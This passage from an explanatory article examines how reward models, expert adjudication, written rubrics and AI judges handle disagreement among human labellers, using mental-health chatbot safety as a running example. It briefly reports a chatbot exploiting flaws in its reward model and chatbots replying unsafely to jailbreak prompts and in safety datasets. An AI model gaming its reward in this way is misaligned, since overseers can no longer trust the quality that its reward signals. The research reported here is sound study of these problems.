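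Ratings capture some of the intensity that votes lose. Ali and colleagues tested this by converting the same five-point toxicity ratings into simpler scales before training. Training on the five-point version lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point version and 0.198 for a binary one. The binary version also left out neutral ratings, so it had less data as well as less detail.

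Ratings have their own limits. Someone who thinks an answer could put a person in hospital can only give it the lowest score, which is also the score it might get from someone who merely found it annoying. People also use scales differently. One of the three psychiatrists, for example, gave almost every answer a 2 for boundaries. Giving strong feelings more weight isn't always wise either, and Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

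### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward model ranks answers by Borda count if labellers compare every pair of answers equally often and the model is free to give any scores. Under this voting rule, an answer's score is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. When there are more than two answers, the resulting ranking may not match the majority's preference.

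The rule can reverse a majority's preference. Suppose the medication message has a third answer, C, a curt refusal to discuss medicines, and 60% of labellers rank the warm answer first, the cautious one second and the refusal last. The other 40% think the warm answer is dangerous, so they rank the cautious one first, the refusal second and the warm one last.

- A beats B with 60% of people and beats C with 60%, for a Borda count of 0.60.
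- B beats A with 40% and beats C with everyone, for a Borda count of 0.70.
- C beats A with 40% and beats B with nobody, for a Borda count of 0.20.

Although 60% of people prefer A to B, the reward model gives B the highest score because the majority regards B as an acceptable second choice, while the minority puts A last. The rule slightly reflects how strongly people feel, which a vote between A and B would miss. But the result depends on which other answers happen to be in the data, and A would win if the refusal were left out.

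Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer the refusal to the cautious answer, B's count falls to 0.40, C's rises to 0.50, and A wins with 0.60. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers who want to influence a model may have reason to misreport their preferences. Labellers paid by the task probably seldom bother, but users who rate a public chatbot's answers to political questions might.

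Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on real data, using Anthropic's comparisons from 2022. Labellers were instructed to judge about half of these for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves together has no input showing which instruction applied, so the instruction is hidden context.

The researchers then gave each reward model pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. One reply in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The researchers also measured how often each model matched people's choices of the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

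| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Matched people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, pessimistic score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ordinary model trained on both sets preferred the harmful reply a quarter of the time. The distributional model in the table gave each reply a spread of possible scores. It did slightly worse than the ordinary model when the researchers used the average of that spread, and improved only when they used a score near the bottom. This rule gives a low score to a reply that is excellent by one standard and terrible by the other.

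The result supports the idea that combining conflicting labels can hide a danger and that a reward model can learn where labels conflict. It isn't direct evidence about disagreement between people, because the conflict came from two different sets of instructions. The researchers also didn't train a chatbot with the reward model. A developer who knows which instruction produced each label can instead train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and decide openly how to combine them.

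### Do models improve when disagreement stays in the data?

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement by training the same seven models on the same participants' toxicity ratings. The last column shows the number of labels available to each method, which follows from the study's totals of 5,475 ratings for 1,761 answers.

| Method | Change in toxicity | Labels available |
|---|---|---|
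| Every rating kept | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest category | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Full consensus only | −0.039 | about 260 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as requiring consensus did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is informative, and that voting and consensus filtering suppress minority perspectives.

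The consensus result is weak evidence for that conclusion. Raters disagreed about 85.3% of the answers, so requiring consensus kept only about 260 of the 1,761. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves fewer examples, though they don't give the size of each training set. A model trained on 260 answers will usually change less than one trained on 1,761, whether or not disagreement is informative. The experiment didn't train a model on a random 260 answers with all their ratings, which would have separated the effect of having less data from the effect of removing disagreement.

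The result for averaging is a bigger problem for the conclusion. Averaging leaves one number per answer and hides any disagreement, just as a majority vote does, yet it did nearly as well as keeping everything. The benefit seems to have come from using the information in every rating, which a developer can do without preserving the disagreement. If two people rate an answer 1 and a third rates it 5, the majority label is 1, while the average is 2.3, which rounds to 2. The third rating raises the average, but the average alone doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

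Majority voting also did badly because ties were common and Ali and colleagues broke them at random. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale. If their ratings were 2, 3 and 5, no category had a majority, so the label was one of the three, chosen at random. The same thing happened whenever an answer had only two raters and they disagreed. The "majority" was therefore often one randomly chosen rater, which would explain why the method scored so close to using a single rater throughout. A vote among five people choosing between two answers can't be tied, so it may well do better.

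Lower toxicity also doesn't necessarily mean fairer representation. The experiment measured how much each model's toxicity fell, which most developers would welcome, but it didn't test whether the people in the minority preferred the model that had learned from their ratings. Results on general knowledge were inconsistent. Keeping every rating beat consensus filtering by eight percentage points for one model but did worse than filtering for another.

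In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary chatbot training. For each of several datasets, they trained one reward model on the share of votes each answer received and another on majority labels alone. Neither was consistently more accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Majority labels gave higher accuracy with MultiPref (75.9% against 71.7%), while vote shares did with HelpSteer3 (79.4% against 77.7%).

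The reward models trained on MultiPref gave different results when Fang and colleagues used them to train a small chatbot. They scored the chatbot's answers to 500 new prompts with a larger reward model that was not used in the training. The chatbot trained against majority labels soon got worse, which the researchers attribute to its exploiting flaws in the reward model. A likely reason is that majority labels produce larger score gaps, as Fang and colleagues confirmed, so the chatbot gets more reward for any feature that correlates with winning. The two reward models performed about equally well when they only had to pick the best of several finished answers.

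A distributional reward model also deteriorated in this test. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the model's formula for predicting a preference, which divides the difference between two average scores by their combined spread. A difference of 0.25 with a spread of 1 predicts about a 60% preference, and so does a difference of 2.5 with a spread of 10. Votes can't show which pair of values is right, so the model can't reliably separate a small difference in quality from a large one that people dispute.

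Their remedy is to add two rough labels to each answer, recording whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. With these labels the chatbot stayed stable, and accuracy with MultiPref rose to between 78.4% and 82.1%. The extra labels came from other AI models, including strong commercial-scale ones from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so some of the improvement could come from learning from a better judge. A trial in which people supplied the rough labels would be more convincing.

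### Newer ways to keep a minority's view

Slocum and colleagues proposed changing the training objective rather than the labels. In ordinary RLHF, β controls both how close the chatbot stays to the starting model and how far it concentrates on its preferred answers. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, controls that concentration with a separate number, α. If the two answers start out equally likely, the final odds become (p/(1 − p))^(1/α). With α at 1, a 60% majority stays at 60% even when β is small.

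In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method gave more varied answers with less loss of quality than the usual remedy of raising the temperature. When the researchers asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, for instance, the model trained with ordinary DPO kept giving the doctor the same name. Quality fell as α approached 1, or full proportionality, and the best results came from an intermediate value.

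In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a model directly on the distribution of Americans' answers to about 1,500 survey questions, such as how high a priority education spending should be. On a distance measure where 0 means a perfect match with the public's answers, the model improved from an average of 0.22 across the dataset to 0.13 on questions it hadn't seen. Adjusting the temperature, which takes less compute, reached only 0.17.

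The model had just 1 billion parameters. It also lost its ability to write creatively after Jo trained it to match the spread of answers on the game show *Family Feud*. This loss makes the method more attractive for simulating opinion surveys, one of Jo's main purposes, than for building a general assistant.

Another approach changes how the chatbot chooses among finished answers, without changing its training. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) call their version *DARC*. A simple form of it subtracts a penalty from each answer's average rating based on how widely the ratings vary. Suppose the five labellers rate the warm answer 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, and the cautious one 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. The warm answer has the higher average, 3.8 against 3.6. With a penalty of half the standard deviation, the warm answer falls to about 2.98 and the cautious one to about 3.33, so the chatbot chooses the cautious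 answer.

Zou and colleagues report that DARC reduced disagreement and the risk of very poor ratings while keeping average quality competitive. In everyday use nobody has five people's ratings of each new reply, so DARC makes small changes to a reward model's input and estimates disagreement from how much the scores vary. By design, it also favours answers that nobody minds. For the medication message this means more caution, but the least controversial reply to a political or religious question may just be bland.

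Grouping labellers is a compromise between training one model for everyone and training one for each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sorted labellers into clusters by how often they agreed, then trained on each cluster's labels. This worked better than both majority voting and separate models for each labeller, and it needed less computing than the separate models. The tasks were subjective classification problems, so it is still untested whether the method would improve a chatbot.

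### The case for aggregation

Some minority labels are just mistakes. If five people each have a 75% chance of choosing the better answer, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Keeping every label would record those mistakes as a 75–25 division of opinion. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels that criticises voting, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could mean one person misread the post. It also describes the idea that its findings extend to chatbot reward models as an untested hypothesis.

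Slocum and colleagues similarly concede that if disagreement is random error, exaggerating the majority's view cleans up the data in much the same way as a vote. They suggest this as one reason why full proportionality reduced quality, given the low agreement in the Anthropic data they used.

Majority voting is also easy to compute, easy to explain and hard to get badly wrong. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses it instead of Dawid and Skene's method, partly because earlier studies had found that it did better when 10 to 20 fairly accurate labellers judged each item. Preference datasets usually have only three to five labels per item, so that evidence doesn't apply to them directly. But with so few labels, estimates of each person's reliability would also be uncertain, unless the same people labelled a great many items.

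The loss hardly matters for some purposes. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each item. *Whose Gold?* compared the two groups' majority verdicts and found that they conflicted on between 2.5% and 29.8% of items, depending on how conflicts are counted. Yet both sets of labels ranked the dataset's six models in the same order, because many of the differences cancelled out. A developer who only wants to know which of the six models people like best could use either group's labels. However, the same amount of disagreement would change the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time, and a reward model learns from individual items, where the conflicts don't cancel out as well.

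The strongest argument for settling disagreements is that a product has to behave consistently. Given identical messages about stopping medication, a chatbot that reproduced the 3–2 split would congratulate three in five users and urge the other two to contact a doctor, at random. That inconsistency is hard to defend, although variety is welcome when people ask for gift ideas or a story about a doctor.

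Consistency is a reason to choose a single answer, but it doesn't justify choosing the one that three out of five labellers liked, particularly if the other two knew something about relapse that the majority didn't.

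## What happens when an expert, a discussion or a rulebook decides?

A developer can have somebody settle each disputed item instead of counting votes. Researchers call this adjudication. It takes more work than applying a formula, because people have to go back to the item, but they can consider the labellers' reasons. It also gives a few people a lot of influence over the labels.

### Three ways to settle the medication message

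Suppose the five labellers split 3–2 in favour of the warm answer. The developer could send the item to a senior expert, whose choice becomes the gold label, so the label records one person's judgement. A psychiatrist who worries most about relapse would probably choose the cautious answer, but the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agreed so little that another expert might well choose the warm one. The expert also often sees only the items on which labellers disagreed, and so misses any mistake that all of them made.

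The labellers could also discuss the item. Each first records a choice alone, so that nobody starts by copying a confident colleague. They then compare reasons until they all accept one label. Somebody may notice a detail that the others missed, such as the user never mentioning a doctor. But a senior or stubborn member may wear the others down, and the final label looks unanimous either way. It therefore helps if the group can record that it can't agree. The developer can then keep the differing labels, drop the item or refer it to whoever sets the chatbot's policy.

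Finally, a written rule could decide. Suppose the rule is that whenever a user reports stopping psychiatric medication, the chatbot must suggest contacting a doctor. The labellers then only check whether each answer does this, because the person who wrote the rule has already made the judgement. The cautious answer passes and the warm one fails, regardless of which the labellers prefer.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) shows the rule-writer's influence unusually clearly. Clinicians compared three to five AI-written notes on the same medical appointment, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric for scoring such notes. The researchers accepted a rubric only if an AI scorer using it always scored the clinician's best note above the worst. This test confirms that a rubric reflects its writer's judgement, but not that another clinician would agree.

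Researchers often combine these methods. *K-Bench* (2026) tests chatbots in high-risk mental health conversations. Six clinicians received individual feedback on the "expected coding decision" during their training, then filled in a 107-entry rubric for each conversation they rated. The researchers calculated a consensus for each entry, and the principal investigator and a research associate checked it against the transcript and the rubric. The research team's reading of the rubric could therefore affect the labels both before and after the clinicians rated the conversations.

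### Discussion against a vote: photographs of the eye

The cleanest comparison of discussion with voting comes from medical imaging. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists each graded photographs of the back of the eye on a five-point scale of severity. They then reviewed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

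The researchers used this consensus to judge the specialists' original grades on 1,958 photographs. Working alone, the specialists had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that were moderate or worse. A majority vote of the three found 88.1%, missing nearly one in eight of the cases that the same three people recognised after discussion.

Some of these discussions corrected plain mistakes. Dust on a lens, for example, can look like a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is an early sign of the disease. But the specialists also found that it wasn't always clear from the standard definitions where one grade ended and the next began, so they agreed on more precise ones. Their consensus therefore reflected both what was in the photographs and the definitions they had chosen, and three other specialists might have drawn the lines between grades differently.

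The effect of adjudication on the trained model is less clear. Krause and colleagues trained the model on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades. They used a further 3,737 photographs with consensus grades only to choose settings such as the image resolution and the design of the network. In detecting moderate or worse disease, the new model had an AUC of 0.986, against 0.942 for an earlier model. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random diseased eye a higher score than a random healthy one, so the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 5.8% to 1.4%. But the new model also had more training data, sharper images and a newer design, and the study didn't separate their effects from that of the consensus grades.

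The benefit for testing is clearer. When the researchers gave the model sharper images, its AUC for mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus grades, but barely changed when measured against majority votes. Errors in the majority votes had hidden most of the improvement. For the same reason, a chatbot developer who tests new models against majority votes could discard a change that had made the answers better.

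Less of this applies to disputes about what a chatbot ought to do. A microaneurysm is either in the eye or not, and a doctor can examine the patient again. Labellers who discuss the medication message can also catch things they overlooked, but if their values differ, they may agree only because someone has compromised or given in.

### Gold labels against a crowd

In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) examined how often experts' gold labels for chatbot safety conflict with a crowd's verdicts. They used the 350 conversations in DICES that 123 people had rated. They left out 19 people whose ratings looked careless and compared the other 104 people's ratings with those of trust and safety experts, who typically write the guidelines that such raters follow.

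| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The crowd's majority verdict conflicted with the experts' label on 34% of the conversations. When experts considered a conversation unsafe, the majority called it safe 60% of the time, but when experts considered it safe, the majority called it unsafe only 8% of the time. Someone who always voted with the majority would match the experts 66% of the time, which is below the roughly 75% agreement that OpenAI looked for when it hired InstructGPT's contractors.

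Some of the conflicts seem to come from differences in what people knew about company policy. In one conversation, a user talked excitedly about setting off fireworks and the chatbot joined in. The experts marked this as unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods, although the rules vary between US states. Across all the conversations, the two groups' ratings matched least on breaches of policy, with a correlation of 0.39, against 0.66 for harmful content.

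Other conflicts are harder to explain by policy. When a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", the chatbot replied enthusiastically. The experts called the reply unsafe, as did 71% of Black raters, 70% of Latino raters and 59% of Asian raters. Only 44% of White raters agreed, so a vote among them would have passed it. An expert's ruling would have upheld the view of most Black raters in this case, although critics of gold labels usually worry that experts will override minorities.

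Wang, Díaz and colleagues suggest treating these conflicts as differences in expertise between the experts, who know institutional policy, and the crowd, who know harm from experience. That fits the fireworks example better than the lynching tree example, where some raters may have missed the reference. The dataset contains only one expert label per conversation and no information about the experts' backgrounds, so nobody can tell how often another expert would have agreed.

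### Why teams with the same data write different rules

When labellers disagree, their team can write more detailed guidelines. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (*Common Law Annotations*, 2023) tested what happens when several teams do this separately. Six pairs of researchers, each acting as a research group, worked on replies from the same eight chatbots. All six pairs started with the same one-sentence definitions of three qualities: how appropriate a reply was, how much information it contained and how human it seemed.

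Two of the pairs followed the full procedure. Both partners rated 50 replies on a five-point scale, then spent half an hour discussing their disagreements and settling on rules for awkward cases. They rated the same 50 replies again in a different order, repeated this until their average kappa reached 0.7, and then moved on to new replies.

Both pairs reached the target, but on all three qualities the researchers agreed more with their own partners than with the other pair. Lee and colleagues compare this to common law, in which courts in different countries build up different precedents. The pairs diverged least on appropriateness, perhaps because people already share a fairly clear idea of what it means.

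With only two pairs, the experiment can't show how large the drift would usually be. Rating the same replies repeatedly may also have inflated agreement, since partners could remember what they had decided. The other four pairs got new replies in every round, and none reached a kappa of 0.7. Even so, the experiment shows why high agreement within one company is weak evidence that another company would label the same data the same way. Both could report a kappa above 0.7 and still train their chatbots to behave differently.

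### Did VERA-MH get better labels or narrower questions?

Clinical safety is a hard test for written rules because experts disagree so much without them. VERA-MH, developed mainly at the mental health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to simulated users who may be suicidal. It covers five areas, including whether the chatbot detects a risk, asks about it and guides the user towards human help.

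In the pilot described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), pairs of clinicians gave the same rating between 36% and 48% of the time, depending on the area. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), a later study, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the pilot's are raw percentages and alpha corrects for chance agreement.

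The published counts allow a fairer comparison. In the later study, three clinicians rated 90 conversations in each of the five areas, giving 450 sets of ratings. They were unanimous on 336, split 2–1 on 113 and gave three different ratings on one. On average, two clinicians agreed 83% of the time, compared with 43% across all areas in the pilot.

Correcting for chance makes the improvement look even larger. The pilot's clinicians chose "best practice" 46% of the time and "actively damaging" 7%. Most of their other ratings were "missed opportunity" or "neutral", which the researchers counted as the same rating. People choosing at random in those proportions would agree about 40% of the time, so the clinicians had agreed only slightly more often than chance.

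Several things changed between the two studies:

| | Pilot | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 15 | Six, all employed by Spring Health |
| Training | Limited | Training and calibration, with feedback after every 30 conversations |
| Options in each area | Five, some hard to tell apart | Four |
| How clinicians chose a rating | Overall judgement, using an early rubric | 30 specific items, with the most serious problem setting the rating |
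| Pairs of ratings that matched | 43% | 83% |

The conversations were also different. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, credit the narrower questions with making both clinicians and AI judges more consistent. They may be right, but the questions, the training, the choice of clinicians and the conversations all changed at once, so the studies can't show how much each contributed. Bentley and colleagues warn that people who work for the same organisation may agree more because they share its procedures and culture.

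The narrower questions also moved some of the hardest decisions from the clinicians to the people who wrote the VERA-MH rubric. If a user shows signs of risk and the chatbot never clarifies whether they are safe or having suicidal thoughts, the rating is "high potential for harm". If the chatbot fails to remind the user that it is an AI, the rating is the milder "suboptimal". Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists were deeply divided over how much such reminders matter, but clinicians using VERA-MH don't have to settle that question.

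This is still an improvement, because a clinician who thinks the reminder is essential can point to the rule and argue for changing it. That is much harder when the disagreement is hidden in an average score. But agreement on whether a chatbot followed a rule doesn't show that the rule protects anyone. All the conversations were simulated, and Bentley and colleagues say they don't yet know whether the ratings predict what happens to real users.

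The rubric can also turn a small disagreement into a large one, because a single item can move a rating from the top of the scale to the bottom. As a result, the most common mismatch was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which made up 27.5% of all mismatched pairs.

### When clinicians disagree about whether a rule applies

Detailed rules don't always produce high agreement. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers, using 22 criteria that clinicians had helped refine over 11 rounds of review. Three clinicians then independently rated each of 30 conversations, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.55.

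Their rubric wasn't necessarily worse than VERA-MH's, since the conversations, categories and training all differed. But most of the disagreement was about whether a criterion applied at all, which suggests a limit to what rules can settle. A rule can require a chatbot to ask about suicide once a teenager shows signs of risk, but somebody still has to decide whether a vague remark is such a sign. The clinicians also found it hard to balance asking about risks early against raising worries that the teenager didn't have.

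The option to mark a criterion as "partly met" also caused trouble, because clinicians struggled to tell a partial failure from a complete one. A yes-or-no question would probably have increased agreement, but it would have hidden the difference between a chatbot that gave some help and one that gave none.

### HealthBench and the criteria that physicians accept

OpenAI's HealthBench uses written criteria to test chatbots across medicine. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote criteria for individual conversations. OpenAI also published a smaller version built around 34 criteria that physicians had approved by consensus, such as whether a chatbot recommends emergency care when someone needs it.

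Selecting criteria in this way keeps one physician's eccentric views out of the test, but it also excludes questions on which physicians disagree, however important. A chatbot could therefore do very well on a test that doesn't measure how it handles those questions.

Agreeing on a criterion is also easier than agreeing on whether an answer meets it. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreements over whether answers met these consensus criteria. Nearly every physician might accept that a chatbot should ask for missing information before giving advice, but two of them could still disagree about whether the medication message contains enough.

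### Rules that settle disputes in advance

AI companies also publish general rules for how their chatbots should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents describe in ordinary language what a model should do, including when two aims such as helpfulness and safety conflict. They can therefore settle a dispute before any labeller sees the conversation.

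Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, is one way to apply such rules. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to written principles. An AI judge then used the principles to choose the less harmful of two answers, and its choices became preference data. Under this method, the result for the medication message depends on the principles and how the judge interprets them, not on a vote.

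Mock and colleagues provide some evidence of what a written rule can change. They tested 18 chatbots with and without instructions based on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria without the instructions and 24.9% with them. Failures involving emotional dependence, which the instructions specifically mentioned, fell from 54% to 15%. But the chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, with or without the instructions. The instructions worked much better when a chatbot only had to avoid a named behaviour than when it had to recognise a situation. Training the chatbots on the same principles, rather than putting them in the instructions, might have had a different effect.

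Companies have sometimes asked the public to help write the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A model trained on the resulting constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people from various countries, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and revised some of the parts they disagreed with. These exercises give more people a say, but voting on principles has the same problems as voting on individual answers. Two people can also vote for the same principle and expect it to produce different replies to the medication message.

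VERA-MH's developers instead invited comments on a draft for 60 days. Contributors included clinicians, AI developers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. The developers say they incorporated the feedback, but they don't separate the changes it prompted from their own revisions.

### How do AI judges treat disputed items?

A written rule is most useful to a developer if an AI judge can apply it to thousands of answers. But in the VERA-MH pilot, the AI judge was much more lenient than the clinicians. It chose "best practice" for 88% of its ratings, compared with 46% for the clinicians, and never chose "actively damaging".

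In the later study, the judge answered the same specific questions as the clinicians, and its agreement with their majority verdict had an alpha of 0.81. But it still missed between 15% and 23% of the majority's "high potential for harm" ratings, depending on which model was the judge.

These figures measure how well the judge reproduces the majority rating, but the clinicians were not unanimous on a quarter of the ratings. The researchers replaced each 2–1 split with the majority's choice before comparing the judge with the consensus. Mock and colleagues left out 46 of their 658 items because no two clinicians had chosen the same category. Their chosen judge matched the majority on 91% of the rest, but chance alone would produce roughly 76% agreement because most criteria didn't apply to most conversations. The judge's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63.

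An AI judge can also make a disputed question look settled. In their work on diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently pick a winner when people are split. When Bentley and colleagues ran the same model five times on the same conversations, its ratings had an alpha of 0.92 to 0.98, far higher than the agreement among clinicians. A developer who repeats a judgement to check it will therefore usually get the same answer, even if clinicians would be divided. Using several different models would help somewhat, since the alpha between models was only 0.78, but that figure doesn't show whether the models disagree about the same conversations as clinicians do.

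*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) went further and used an AI judge's scores to train a chatbot. The judge rated simulated therapy sessions on a standard scale for cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thinking and behaviour. It also flagged four kinds of safety failure. When the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these scores, its average skill rating from human experts rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale of 0 to 1, and its rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20.

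The researchers still had to decide how to weigh skills against safety failures in the reward, which no clinical scale could determine. They added up the skill scores, each between 0 and 1, and subtracted 0.1 for each kind of safety failure. A one-point improvement on a skill's original scale of 0 to 6 added about 0.17, so a chatbot that ignored an imminent crisis could more than offset the penalty by scoring one point higher on setting homework. Safety improved anyway, but a different penalty could have produced a different chatbot from the same expert ratings.

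The researchers also rewarded only nine of the scale's 11 skills. They left out guided discovery and one other skill because the two human experts had agreed least on how to score them. In guided discovery, a therapist asks questions that help patients reach their own conclusions. Leaving it out made the reward more reliable, but the chatbot then got no credit for a recognised part of good therapy.

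## Do these choices make the chatbot overconfident?

When labellers disagree, a vote, an expert's ruling or a written rule replaces their differing answers with a single label, so a model trained on those labels may become overconfident. Labelling clearly contributes to reward models' overconfidence about what people prefer, but its role in chatbots' overconfidence about facts is much harder to establish.

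### Reward models stay decisive when people disagree

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One version learned from the majority's verdict on each pair of answers, and another learned from every labeller's choice. The researchers then took 500 new pairs from each dataset and recorded the probability that each model gave to the answer it scored higher. These are the averages for MultiPref:

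| Type of pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Most labellers called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Labellers favoured different answers | 0.798 | 0.663 |

The model trained on majority labels was as confident on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. Only four people judged each pair, so the most lopsided vote possible on a disputed pair was 3–1, or 75%. The model's average confidence of 80% on disputed pairs is therefore higher than the votes justify.

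Training on every label lowered the model's confidence by 12 to 14 points, both on disputed pairs and on pairs where people agreed. This removed much of the overconfidence on the disputed pairs but made the model underconfident on the others. The earlier calculation of how training enlarges a majority assumed that the reward model had learned each split exactly, which these models had not.

A likely reason is that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement between labellers only by giving both answers similar scores. Answers that labellers disagree about often differ a lot, for instance in length or because only one refuses the request, and reward models learn to score those features.

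A different kind of reward model, fitted to HelpSteer2's ratings from 1 to 5, did slightly better. When it learned from combined ratings, its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points on pairs where labellers agreed and 1.22 on pairs where they disagreed. But the average gap rose to 1.34 on pairs where labellers strongly preferred opposite answers.

AI judges behaved much like the Bradley-Terry models. The one that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where labellers disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed.

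### Can a reward model learn to recognise a dispute?

The researchers also checked whether a small gap between two scores was a useful sign of dispute. They used AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the eye study. Here it is the chance that a random pair with strongly opposed labellers looks more disputed from the model's scores than a random pair without them. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect detection would give 1.

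The ordinary reward models scored slightly below 0.5, so Zhang and colleagues trained distributional ones, which predict an average score and a spread for each answer. They treated a difference of less than 0.5 between two scores as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training adjusted the averages and spreads until the predicted proportions of each came close to those in the labels.

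Suppose two answers have the same average score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 across labellers, the model predicts that about 90% of people will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that only 13% will call it a tie and 62% will have a strong preference, split evenly between the two answers. Recording ties and strength of preference therefore helps with the weakness that Fang and colleagues found in distributional models trained on votes alone.

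| Reward model | Matched labellers' choices in MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| One score per answer, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Average and spread, trained only on which answer won | 53.3% | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Average and spread, trained on ties and strengths too | 66.4% | 0.615 | 0.582 |

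Another model, which predicted how many labellers would give each rating from 1 to 5, scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The best distributional models therefore scored about 0.16 higher than the ordinary ones on each dataset, and they matched labellers' choices about as often.

They are still weak detectors. An AUROC of 0.615 means that the model puts a disputed pair and an undisputed one in the right order about 62% of the time. The estimate is also rough, because strong opposing preferences occur in about 11% of MultiPref, so only about 55 of the 500 test pairs would have them.

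### Many labels on a few prompts, or one label on many?

The results of Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, suggest that a reward model meant to predict how many people prefer an answer may not need many labellers for every item. They trained AI judges to state the probability that people would prefer answer B to answer A, and compared two ways of using 50,000 labels. Some judges learned from 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, by supervised fine-tuning on the share of labels that favoured B, while others learned from 50,000 prompts with one label each, by reinforcement learning.

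One label can't show a 60–40 split, but a suitable reward lets a judge learn the split from many similar items. The most successful reward was

1 − (p − y)²

where p is the judge's stated probability that B is better, and y is 1 if the labeller chose B and 0 otherwise. If 60% of people choose B on items of a certain kind, the judge's average reward depends on p as follows:

- At p = 1, it is 0.60.
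- At p = 0.5, it is 0.75.
- At p = 0.6, it is 0.76, the highest possible.

The judge therefore does best by stating the true share, even though every label it sees is a plain A or B.

With this reward, the single-label judges did better on 1,000 new prompts. For a judge built on Google's Gemma 2 model, the mean squared error was 0.076 with single labels and 0.097 with ten, or typical errors of about 28 and 31 percentage points. Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped the two answers, an untrained Qwen judge prompted for its confidence picked the same winner only 50% of the time, compared with 90% for the single-label version.

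The experiment doesn't show that single labels are better in themselves, because the training method changed along with the data. Nobody used reinforcement learning on the 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. When the reward punished confident mistakes more severely, the single-label Qwen judge had a larger error than either ten-label Qwen judge.

The labels also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model told to play various characters. Real labellers might disagree in less predictable ways. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,000 comparisons by human experts. The single-label Gemma judge matched the majority 73.2% of the time, against 72.5% for the better of the two ten-label versions. But this test used only the majority's choice, so it didn't show whether the judges could predict how people would split.

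Temperature scaling, a much simpler fix, worked almost as well. It divides a judge's raw scores by a single number, which researchers choose using a separate set of labelled examples. This reduced the untrained Gemma judge's error from 0.116 to 0.084, lower than the error after training on ten labels per prompt, without changing the judge's choice of winner.

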